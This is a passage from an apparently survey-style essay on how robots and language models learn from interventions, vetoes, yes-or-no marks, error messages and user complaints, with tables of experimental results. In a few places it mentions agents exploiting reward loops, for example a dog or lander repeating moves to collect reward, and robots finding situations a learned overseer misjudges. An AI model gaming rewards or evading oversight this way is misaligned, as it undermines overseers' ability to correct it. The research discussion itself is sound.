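Luo and colleagues tested this with a person supervising a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a piece of cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

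The robot could learn from the timing of the interventions, the person's actions during them, and five imperfect recorded runs that the researchers supplied at the start. The experiment with the real arm doesn't separate their effects, but the simulations partly do. In one condition, a simulated expert intervened when its own action was better than the robot's. In another, it took over at random moments, so the timing contained no information about the task. The table shows averages over experts of different skill. Scores for walking and hopping are relative to a reference score of 100, and those for the pen are success rates in per cent.

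| Task | Imitating the starting recordings | RLIF, random timing | RLIF, informed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 54 | 35 | 78 |
| Walking | 44 | 67 | 104 |
| Hopping | 65 | 91 | 109 |

Informed timing helped on every task. It more than doubled the success rate with the pen, but the hopping robot did fairly well without it. These simulations started with recordings of 10 or 50 expert runs. The algorithm gave every step in them a reward of 0, the highest possible, which amounts to assuming that no overseer would have interrupted those runs. RLIF therefore had demonstrations to learn from here, although it uses no task reward.

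The timing of the expert's takeovers mattered much more than its actions during them. One simulated expert could walk only about 20% as well as the reference. A robot that imitated this expert's takeovers scored 12, while RLIF scored 103. But RLIF's high score depended on the expert judging walking much better than it could walk. When the expert's judgement was also poor, RLIF scored 34. Luo and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions about when the expert intervenes, that RLIF's maximum shortfall depends on whichever is better, the expert's judgement or its skill at the task. For imitation, the maximum shortfall depends on the expert's skill.

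An agent can learn from interventions alone if they are informative enough. On a simulated six-by-six grid, the overseer tended to intervene whenever a move was worse than its own, and the agent learned the exact route to the goal within 20 rounds of five runs each. Later work on RIFT showed how RLIF fails when the overseer objects to fewer actions, as with the lander that stayed in the air.

### Learning from what the overseer does next

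A person who takes the controls stops the robot and then gives a short demonstration. Spencer and colleagues had already used both the stop and the demonstration in their driving algorithm. Two later methods differ in how they treat periods when the person doesn't intervene and how much weight they give the demonstration.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, let the robot learn from silence too, using a formula in which the person steps in only when it is worth the effort:

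P(intervene) = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If her action would be better by 1 and stepping in takes no effort, she intervenes 84% of the time. If c is 3, she intervenes 2% of the time. So her silence is good evidence that the robot is doing well only when stepping in is easy.

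One experiment tested learning from stops on a robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its starting policy came from 120 demonstrations and couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while methods that imitated the supervisor's takeovers barely improved.

Twelve runs is very little practice, but the robot also had the 120 demonstrations and the person's corrections during the runs. It also needed a lot of attention. In a separate study with ten people, participants intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The formula predicted when they would intervene more accurately than an ordinary neural network did. But it uses only information from the current moment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

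*Q-OIL* gives reasons to be cautious about people's corrections. It estimates that the actions people took after intervening implied a path to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than before. This may be because people who take over a stuck robot have to improvise from an awkward position.

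The algorithm therefore treats a takeover as a suggestion. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions like those the person took. The bonus creates the opposite danger to a penalty, because the robot could learn to value the mistakes that lead to a takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step before the takeover would be credited with 99% of the bonus. *Q-OIL* avoids this by keeping a second estimate of value that leaves out the bonus, and uses it to judge what each action leads to.

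The researchers tried it on a two-armed robot with a large pretrained model, which they had first adapted to each task with 25 demonstrations. The comparison method used the same task reward and also imitated the takeovers, but had no bonus.

| Task | Measure | Comparison method | *Q-OIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success rate | 0% | 50% |
| | Training steps under human control | 25% | 18% |
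| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success rate | 30% | 70% |
| | Training steps under human control | 24% | 11% |

The coffee figures come from only ten test runs per method, so they are rough. The researchers also had four people supervise six algorithms on two simulated tasks. RLIF learned neither task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. It had taken 20 minutes to learn to insert the peg with a person supervising, so its success seems to depend on the task and the overseer, and perhaps on the starting recordings.

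All these methods need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of that job to a second learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort. The 2017 Blocker did a simpler version of this job, and its failure in Road Runner suggests testing whether a robot in training can find situations that the newer system's learned overseer misjudges.

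## Human teachers: what people can give and what it costs them

In the robot experiments, people watched machines for minutes or hours so that the machines could learn from their interventions. Whether this is a good use of their time depends on how hard each kind of feedback is to give and what people mean by it. The simulated studies had to make assumptions about both, but other researchers have measured them in studies with 12 to 144 participants.

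### Judging can be harder than showing

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, asked 144 people to give four kinds of feedback. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and half on captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions of each kind and then ranked the four methods.

| Method | Landing task | Caption task | Rank, landing | Rank, captions |
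|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the spacecraft | Type a caption | 1 | 3 |
| Categorising | Thumbs up or down on one video | Thumbs up or down on one caption | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best stretch of a video | Mark the parts of the photo that justify a caption | 4 | 4 |

Participants found evaluation the most demanding and frustrating method in both tasks, and it took them the longest. In the landing task, they took longer to choose between two videos than to fly the spacecraft themselves, and were less confident in their choices than in their flying.

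People can dislike judging a robot's behaviour, though designers often assume they find it easier than giving a demonstration. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum have the teacher split a robot's run into good and bad stretches, partly to reduce the teacher's effort, but they tested the method only in simulation. Koppol and colleagues' participants disliked a similar job more than any other in the study.

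A thumbs-down on a finished run is close to a veto, and it was among the easiest feedback to give. Koppol and colleagues group the off switch with evaluating, because a stop also divides a run into acceptable and unacceptable parts. But pressing a button during a run is a different task from moving a slider over a finished video, so the poor ratings for evaluating may not apply to emergency stops.

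One measure of effort conflicted with the ratings. While answering, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slow reactions were supposed to indicate a high mental load, but in the caption task people reacted fastest while evaluating, the method they had rated hardest. None of these measures shows how much a machine could have learned from the answers.

### How long a yes or no takes

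Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed people as they taught a humanoid robot. Eighteen participants guided its arm through pouring cereal, adding salt and pouring a soft drink, demonstrating each skill twice. The robot then asked two scripted questions about each skill. It asked for a yes or no on a movement it had just performed, asked for another demonstration, or asked whether some feature of the task mattered.

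| Question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I pour cereal like this? | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Can I pour at different heights? | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Can you show me how to add salt from here? | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |

People took seven times as long to give a demonstration as to say yes or no. But they had to wait for the robot to perform the whole movement before they could judge it, and counting that time, a demonstration took only 1.8 times as long. *INQUIRE* assumed a ratio of four to one, which lies between these figures. The ratio of 1.8 applies when someone has to stop what they are doing to watch, and the ratio of seven applies when they are watching anyway.

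The short answers also left out some participants' reservations. Seventeen of the 18 answered the question about cereal with a plain yes or no. Some doubted that the robot would understand anything more and mentioned their reservations only in the questionnaire. One participant's yes would have taught the robot that the movement was always fine, but the participant wrote, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal."

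In a separate experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had twelve people learn four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain order, by watching videos and asking questions. They asked an average of 41 questions each, and 81% of the questions called for a yes or no. But only 14% were requests for a verdict on an action, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. The other 82% were about features, such as whether it mattered how they held a block. People therefore seem content with yes-or-no answers as long as they can choose what to ask about. An agent under veto-only oversight can ask only for verdicts, which these learners seldom requested.

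Teachers don't seem to mind being asked some questions. In Cakmak's *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), people thought a robot that asked questions was more intelligent and easier to teach than one that only received examples. But Cakmak and Thomaz report that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore questions they consider bad.

A very informative question can still give the teacher the wrong idea of what the learner knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path with a high one, and the high path may not stack the dishes at all. Someone watching would conclude that the robot still doesn't know where they go, and might waste time teaching it that again. Habibian and colleagues'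 robot instead chooses questions that also reveal what it already knows, and it learned as quickly as robots that chose questions only for how informative the answers would be.

### Punishment as a message

A learner can misuse feedback even when the teacher gives it carefully. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people use rewards and punishments as incentives or to tell the learner which actions are right.

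The two purposes call for different feedback. Suppose an owner who wants her dog to walk up a path to the house gives it a treat worth 1 for each step forward and a scolding worth −0.5 for each step back. A dog that takes this as a message goes to the house, but one that wants the highest total reward walks back and forth, because each step forward and back earns it a net 0.5. An owner who understood this would give smaller treats for the steps along the way or punish backward steps more.

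In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. They saw each possible step separately and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked them which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would like overall. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. One loop, along the path, down through the garden and back to the start, earned an average of 1.2 points per lap.

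The result also held without treats and shocks. In a second version, 80 people gave either only physical feedback, such as a tap or a rub, or only verbal feedback. About nine in ten people in each group created such loops.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the loops were a temporary teaching aid that people later withdraw, using a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever the participants did. After two perfect days, a loop through the garden earned 0.67 points. After seven, it earned 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, although people were still rewarding the individual steps.

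A teacher who only gives vetoes can't create a loop that earns reward, since no step scores above zero. But an agent that treats vetoes as penalties can still walk back and forth forever without losing anything, like the lander that stayed in the air. Sixteen of the 39 teachers in the first experiment would have allowed this, because they rewarded nearly any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. They were marking where the dog was allowed to be, as a veto does, and leaving the dog to work out where to go. Another 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones.

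People also expect others to understand punishment as a message. Participants in *Punishment*, a study of what penalties convey, expected a harmless punishment to work as well as one that harms the offender, as long as it communicates disapproval, and in some situations they preferred it. Someone who presses stop is therefore probably telling the agent something, and an agent that treats the stop only as a penalty will miss it.

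The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that positive feedback also lets a learner stop exploring once it has tried the best action. An agent that receives only vetoes never gets that signal.

### How a robot's record changes what silence means

In the dog-training sessions that Loftin and colleagues classified, silence meant different things from different teachers. Its meaning also depends on the learner. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and guide it whenever they chose. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The robot was actually following a script, and without help it would succeed in either 25% or 75%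 of its 64 attempts.

People let fewer of the better robot's mistakes through than of the worse one's. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot more. The first two rows of this table give their results, and we calculated the last two from them.

| | Weak robot (25%) | Strong robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people let through | 11.3% | 2.8% |
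| Successes that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Chance that an uninterrupted attempt was a failure | 26% | 1% |
| Chance that an interrupted attempt would have succeeded | 0.8% | 23% |

Participants also intervened about a second earlier when the robot was strong than when it was weak, in two of the three movement styles. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly failing, but held the strong one to a higher standard.

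The last two rows differ partly because the strong robot failed less often. People also interrupted its successes more often than the weak robot's, which made the difference in the last row much larger. If they had interrupted both robots' successes at the same low rate as the weak robot's, about 6% of the strong robot's interrupted attempts would have been successes, instead of 23%.

Wang and colleagues advise designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. They base this on a separate figure for failures among uninterrupted attempts, which doesn't fit their own rates of missed corrections. The rates in the table instead imply that silence is more reliable, and interruptions less reliable, when the robot is competent.

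An agent that learned only whether someone intervened would get about 0.5 bits per attempt from either group, according to the noisy-channel formula, compared with 0.81 bits from a perfect overseer. The people in both groups were attentive and were watching one robot do a simple task, so an overseer with many permission prompts to answer may do worse.

A mistaken correction also does less harm than a mistaken veto. When people in this study interrupted a good attempt, they would usually still guide the shape to the right hole, and Wang and colleagues argue that the robot could learn from that. A needless veto would only teach it that a good attempt was bad. If people also become stricter as a single robot improves, which this study did not test, mistaken vetoes will become more common while justified ones become rare.

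### Showing and telling

In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when they are trying to teach it than when they are simply doing it. Ana might normally book the 10:40 flight, but choose a much more expensive afternoon one to show her assistant that she avoids mornings. An assistant that took this for an ordinary booking could conclude that she doesn't care about price.

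Demonstrations also don't reveal what the teacher was paying attention to. Someone who shows a robot how to move a cup of coffee may keep it upright every time but carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the teacher had too much else to think about.

The robot can ask about this in words. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compare this with the variation expected if the teacher were controlling it. If a relevant feature varies too much, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

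Twelve people tested this way of asking with a real robot arm that carried a mug. Merker and colleagues told them all the goals in advance, including keeping the mug away from the laptop and from people. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned to, to show them what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature, and the researchers made sure it named the right one. Participants who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Those who heard the feature's name mostly emphasised it in their demonstrations.

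Five participants liked the explanation best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. Participants rated their mental effort about the same in all three conditions.

Teaching in words works only if both sides understand them. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, some participants, none of them native English speakers, didn't understand the robot's questions about features, and the experimenter had to repeat them. Excluding these cases lowers the average time to answer from 7.2 seconds to 4.1.

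Gestures can convey some things that are hard to put into words. When people were the learners, 62% of their questions involved handling or pointing at objects, for example tilting a block while asking whether the angle mattered. They gestured more for movements, which are hard to describe, than for goals. The robot asked about the angle of its hand by holding the bottle at that angle, so its teachers didn't need a technical description.

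### Learning per minute

Merker and colleagues report how much the robot learned and how long each demonstration took, so we can calculate how much it learned per minute of the teacher's time. They trained the robot on a fixed set of earlier demonstrations plus three new ones, then measured the change in the quality of the paths it chose. A change of 1 equals the full range of quality among the test paths.

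| How the robot asked | Change in quality | Time for three demonstrations | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −0.018 | 52 seconds | −0.021 |
| After showing what it had learned | −0.016 | 44 seconds | −0.022 |
| By naming the feature | +0.021 | 50 seconds | +0.025 |
| By naming the feature, with all demonstrations weighted alike | −0.017 | 50 seconds | −0.020 |

The times exclude listening to the robot, watching it move and preparing for the next demonstration. The gain from naming the feature was small, about 2.5% of the range per minute, but in the other conditions extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse.

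The last row shows that when people knew the feature, they controlled the other features less carefully in their demonstrations. A robot that weighted everything equally would have inferred that they didn't care about those other features. Merker and colleagues' robot relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the feature it had named and on the old ones for the rest. When the researchers used this weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. But a robot has little reason to assume that people were concentrating on a particular feature unless it has asked them to.

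Nobody gave vetoes in this study, but we can make a rough comparison by combining the times Cakmak and Thomaz reported with the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The table shows how much an agent must learn from a demonstration to match the most it could learn from yes-or-no answers in the same time.

| Share of proposals refused | Most that one answer can teach | Needed from a demonstration, counting the robot's time to ask | Needed, counting only the time to answer |
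|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1.8 bits | 7.3 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.85 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.59 bits |

If Ana's favourite is equally likely to be any of forty flights, the assistant could learn up to 5.3 bits from watching her book it. That is more than enough in every row except when she refuses half the proposals and is watching anyway. Later demonstrations would probably teach the assistant less, as in the simulations.

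### Where quick answers do better

People can sometimes judge an action that they would find hard to demonstrate. In one of its questions about cereal, the robot poured from an unusual direction. This was a good way to pour, but none of the 18 participants had shown it, probably because the arm was awkward to guide into that position. The robot could add the movement after a single yes, but it would never have found it by only imitating the participants.

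Quick answers also suit proposals that people can take in at a glance. Participants who worked on captions preferred thumbs up or down to any other method, while those who watched videos of landings ranked it third. Ana can read a proposed flight in a few seconds, but checking a long piece of work before approving it may take her longer than correcting one obvious fault.

In Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 15 people taught a robot arm, with five on each of three tasks. Each person used four learning algorithms and gave each one six pieces of feedback. Mehta and Losey's own algorithm received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, and it had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. The others learned from demonstrations alone or from demonstrations and comparisons.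 Because the algorithms differed as well as the feedback, the result can't be attributed to the mixture alone. But in simulations with a single algorithm, all three kinds of feedback together also beat any one or two of them.

With two of the other algorithms, participants could have switched from demonstrations to corrections, which require them to guide only part of the movement. They kept giving demonstrations because, after the first two, the robot was still so far from what they wanted that showing the whole task again was easier. A veto would have taught the robot very little at that stage.

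## Language models: training on yes-or-no signals and on written feedback

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict existing text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives marks. In mathematics and programming the mark is often just pass or fail, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. Such a mark is as brief as a veto, and a program can mark hundreds of thousands of attempts, so researchers can find out what a model learns from that many yes-or-no answers.

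### One mark for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on an algebra problem, gets one sign wrong in the middle, and fails. The usual training algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, turn the mark into a change to the model:

update = advantage × the direction that makes this answer more likely

Most of the experiments below use the GRPO algorithm as their baseline. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for several attempts at the same problem. A negative advantage makes every token in the answer less likely, including the thousands that came before the error.

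Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, uses this formula to calculate an upper limit on how much a model can learn from one attempt. The model's own text and probabilities fix the direction of the update, so only the advantage depends on what the marker wants. The update therefore carries no more information than the entropy of the advantage, which for a pass-or-fail mark is about one bit, however long the answer is. A model that imitates a written solution gets information from every token. For answers of several thousand tokens, the researchers estimate that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than imitation.

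In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. The right-or-wrong marks for these attempts contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photo. The researchers expected so little information to fit into a small add-on to the model. They trained an add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers and left the model's own 8 billion unchanged. This worked as well as training the whole model. A person who took 3.3 seconds per mark, the time Cakmak and Thomaz measured for a yes or no, would need 293 hours to mark every attempt.

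Most attempts yield less than one bit of information. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. This happens 0.8% of the time when the model passes half of its attempts, 43% when it passes nine in ten, and 92% when it passes one in a hundred. It always happens when the model never passes, so training for longer doesn't help.

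Thinking Machines add that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict the results of its actions could get more information from each attempt.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why this kind of training works when a single mark may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the answer is the model's prior ability. It can already solve many of the problems some of the time, so the marks only have to select among things it can already do. Experiments that used only the marks on wrong answers support this explanation.

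### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn only from being told its answers are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from the attempts that failed, and another only from those that passed. Versions trained with two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, learned from both.

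The researchers then tested each version on three sets of maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved in a single attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
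| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the model that learned only from its failures came within two percentage points of the best result on each test. With 256 attempts, it did at least as well as the untrained model, while the model that learned only from its successes did worse. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% on that test is two problems.

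To see how this works, take a question that Zhu and colleagues use as an illustration. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 away. How many does she have? Suppose the model writes 6, and the program marks the answer wrong. The model keeps a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes the scores as follows:

change for the token it wrote = −s × p × (1 − p)

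change for any other token = s × p × q

Here p is the probability of the token the model wrote, q is the probability of the other token, and s is the step size. The table shows the effect of one penalty with s = 4, which is far larger than in real training.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (written) | 50% | 18% |
| 4 (correct) | 30% | 54% |
| 5 | 19% | 27% |
| 9 | 1% | 1% |

Most of the probability goes to the alternative the model already favoured, here the correct one. If the correct answer had been 9, the penalty would barely have raised its probability, and the model would probably have written 4 and 5 many times before it tried 9. The robot-learning method RIFT relied on its prior in much the same way.

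The factor p × (1 − p) also limits the harm from blaming a whole answer for one error. It is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%, so the probabilities of ordinary words and routine steps hardly change when they appear in a wrong answer. Rewarding a right answer, by contrast, reduces variety, because it lowers the score of every token the model didn't write, including those that begin other correct solutions. This would explain why the model trained only on right answers did worse over 256 attempts.

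A second model, Qwen3-4B, already had much of the skill before this training. It can answer directly or reason at length first, and with long reasoning it already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems in one attempt. The researchers trained it with long reasoning switched off. Learning from wrong answers alone raised its score to 94.0%, while learning from right answers alone didn't improve it.

Training only on penalties for wrong answers stopped working after hundreds of updates, and the models got worse. Adding rewards for right answers, at a tenth of the weight of the penalties, prevented this. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, so a model that starts out weaker at reasoning might gain less.

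These refusals were also much stricter than most vetoes. The program rejects every answer, even an empty one, except the correct one, so the model can't avoid penalties without doing the task. The maths experiments are therefore close to the best case for learning from refusals, in which the overseer vetoes every action except the best one.

Many tasks have no program that can mark the answers, so developers rely on people's judgements. Training on these judgements often requires comparisons between two answers to the same request. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, removes that requirement by using single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. According to *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the method measures how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began, then puts the result through an S-shaped curve.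 With the simplest settings, an undesirable answer scores 0.50 at the start, 0.67 once its probability has halved, 0.91 at a tenth and 0.99 at a hundredth. Once an answer has become much less likely, suppressing it further therefore raises the score very little.

### Error messages instead of marks

A program that crashes usually produces an error message, such as "division by zero" and a line number. Pass-or-fail training discards the message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to find the faulty part of the answer. After a failed attempt, their algorithm gives the model the question and the message, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. Each token then gets its own advantage:

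advantage = log(probability with the message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This feedback makes the model much less likely to produce the few tokens that set the end of the range and barely changes the probability of the rest, so the penalty falls on the mistake instead of the whole answer. In the earlier proofs, naming the first wrong step reduced an exponential search to a short one for a similar reason.

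*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and improves its written instructions. A language model reads a few attempts along with feedback on each, such as compiler errors or a list of failed criteria, and rewrites the instructions. If the new version scores better on the same tasks, the algorithm keeps it as a candidate for further rewriting.

Both methods needed far fewer attempts than training on marks alone:

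| Goal | Attempts with text | Attempts without text |
|---|---|---|
| Match GRPO's best validation score on each of six tasks (Agrawal and colleagues) | 243 to 1,179 | Up to 24,000 |
| Match GRPO's final accuracy on contest programming (Hübotter and colleagues) | A quarter of GRPO's number | GRPO's full run |
| Solve one very hard programming question (Hübotter and colleagues) | 321 | No solution in 2,750 |

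Most of the attempts in the first row were used only to compare versions of the instructions. On four of the tasks, the method matched GRPO after learning from 6 to 179 attempts, few enough for a person to comment on. On new questions, the rewritten instructions beat GRPO in five of the six tasks and averaged 54.9 against 48.9 over all six. The exception was AIME 2025, where they scored 32% against GRPO's 38%.

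The method of Hübotter and colleagues reached a final accuracy of 48.8% on contest programming, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Text has an advantage on questions that the model nearly always fails, because nearly every attempt gets the same mark, but the error messages can differ and show what to change. The researchers picked nine questions so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success. Training on the messages found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for simply trying again.

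The model also needs a way to retain the messages. When the researchers kept them in one long conversation and did no training, the model found a solution in only 36% of runs. It could hold only a limited amount of text, so the oldest messages dropped out as new ones arrived. The model must be able to understand the messages too. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than with pass-or-fail marks.

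### How much of the gain comes from the words

The methods in these comparisons differ in more than their feedback. GRPO adjusts a model's weights, while Agrawal and colleagues' method rewrites the model's instructions and searches through many versions of them. When they kept the written feedback but always revised the best version so far, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, so about half of the gain depended on how they searched.

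Hübotter and colleagues' method also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use without any written feedback, by 70.2% to 66.6%. They showed the model one of its own successful attempts and used that to find the errors in its failed ones. On the programming problems, they tested successful attempts and error messages separately. Training with messages alone reached 39.9%, with successful attempts alone 42.6%, and with both 48.3%. Messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% but had trained for somewhat longer. The large gain came from combining the two.

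In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test that changed the feedback but kept the algorithm. A large model criticised the answers of a much smaller one. The small model read the criticism and tried again, and training then taught it to give the improved answer on the first try. On puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, its first-try accuracy rose from 6% to 80%, compared with 37% for GRPO. On 500 maths problems the difference was much smaller, with 54.8% against 52.6% for GRPO.

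The researchers then replaced each criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and the small model learned less on both the puzzles and the maths. But when they left out the step that trains the first answer, criticisms improved first tries at the puzzles no more than bare verdicts did. The model learned to use a comment it was shown but didn't apply what it had learned to its next first answer.

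The critic in this study had 235 billion parameters and the learner 8 billion, so the criticisms could pass on knowledge that the learner lacked. An overseer who knows no more about programming than her agent couldn't help it as much with code, though she does know more than it does about what she wants.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared levels of feedback between a bare refusal and a full correction. They inserted a single error into good answers to technical questions, for example by reversing a condition so that only users without administrator rights could install a program. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often the models removed the error.

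| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling either model only that something was wrong produced about a third of the improvement that full instructions did. The small model, which found fewer errors on its own, gained more from every kind of feedback. The models revised their answers on the spot, without any training, so the figures measure how well they could use feedback, not how much they would retain.

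### What people write in chats

Comments from users are less reliable than error messages, which are about the task and rarely wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of conversations with chatbots. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Some users in the collections praised the chatbot after it complied with a request it should have refused, so a model that learned to repeat praised answers could become less safe.

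To find out whether the content of complaints is useful for training, the researchers took 20,000 requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. A stronger model wrote new answers, once from the request alone and once after reading the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. They also tried *KTO* with praise and complaints as its labels. These are the results for one of the two collections, on a test of short questions (MT-Bench) and a test of longer, more detailed requests (WildBench):

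| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Reading the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the detailed requests. In the other collection, it made little difference on the short questions and again lowered both scores on the detailed requests. Training on the labels did worse than training on either set of new answers in most columns, but the new answers had an advantage because a stronger model wrote them.

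Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is a mistake when the request is already clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make every pasta recipe vegan would serve most people worse. They used a model to sort real complaints, kept the 48% it classified as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and discarded the rest. Some of the discarded complaints could be the most useful ones for an assistant that works for one person.

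Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that the usual way of scoring answers, in which a language model judges which of two is better, hides the benefit of feedback. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should always have chosen it. With the large model's answers, it did so in 55% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. A model that can't find an error by itself often fails to detect that an answer has fixed it, and may choose the answer with the better style.

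This casts some doubt on the results of Liu and colleagues, who also relied on language models as judges. But the figures for real conversations are uncertain too, because they depend on an automatic check of whether an answer dealt with the complaint. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that check's agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors.

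### Preferences without an answer key

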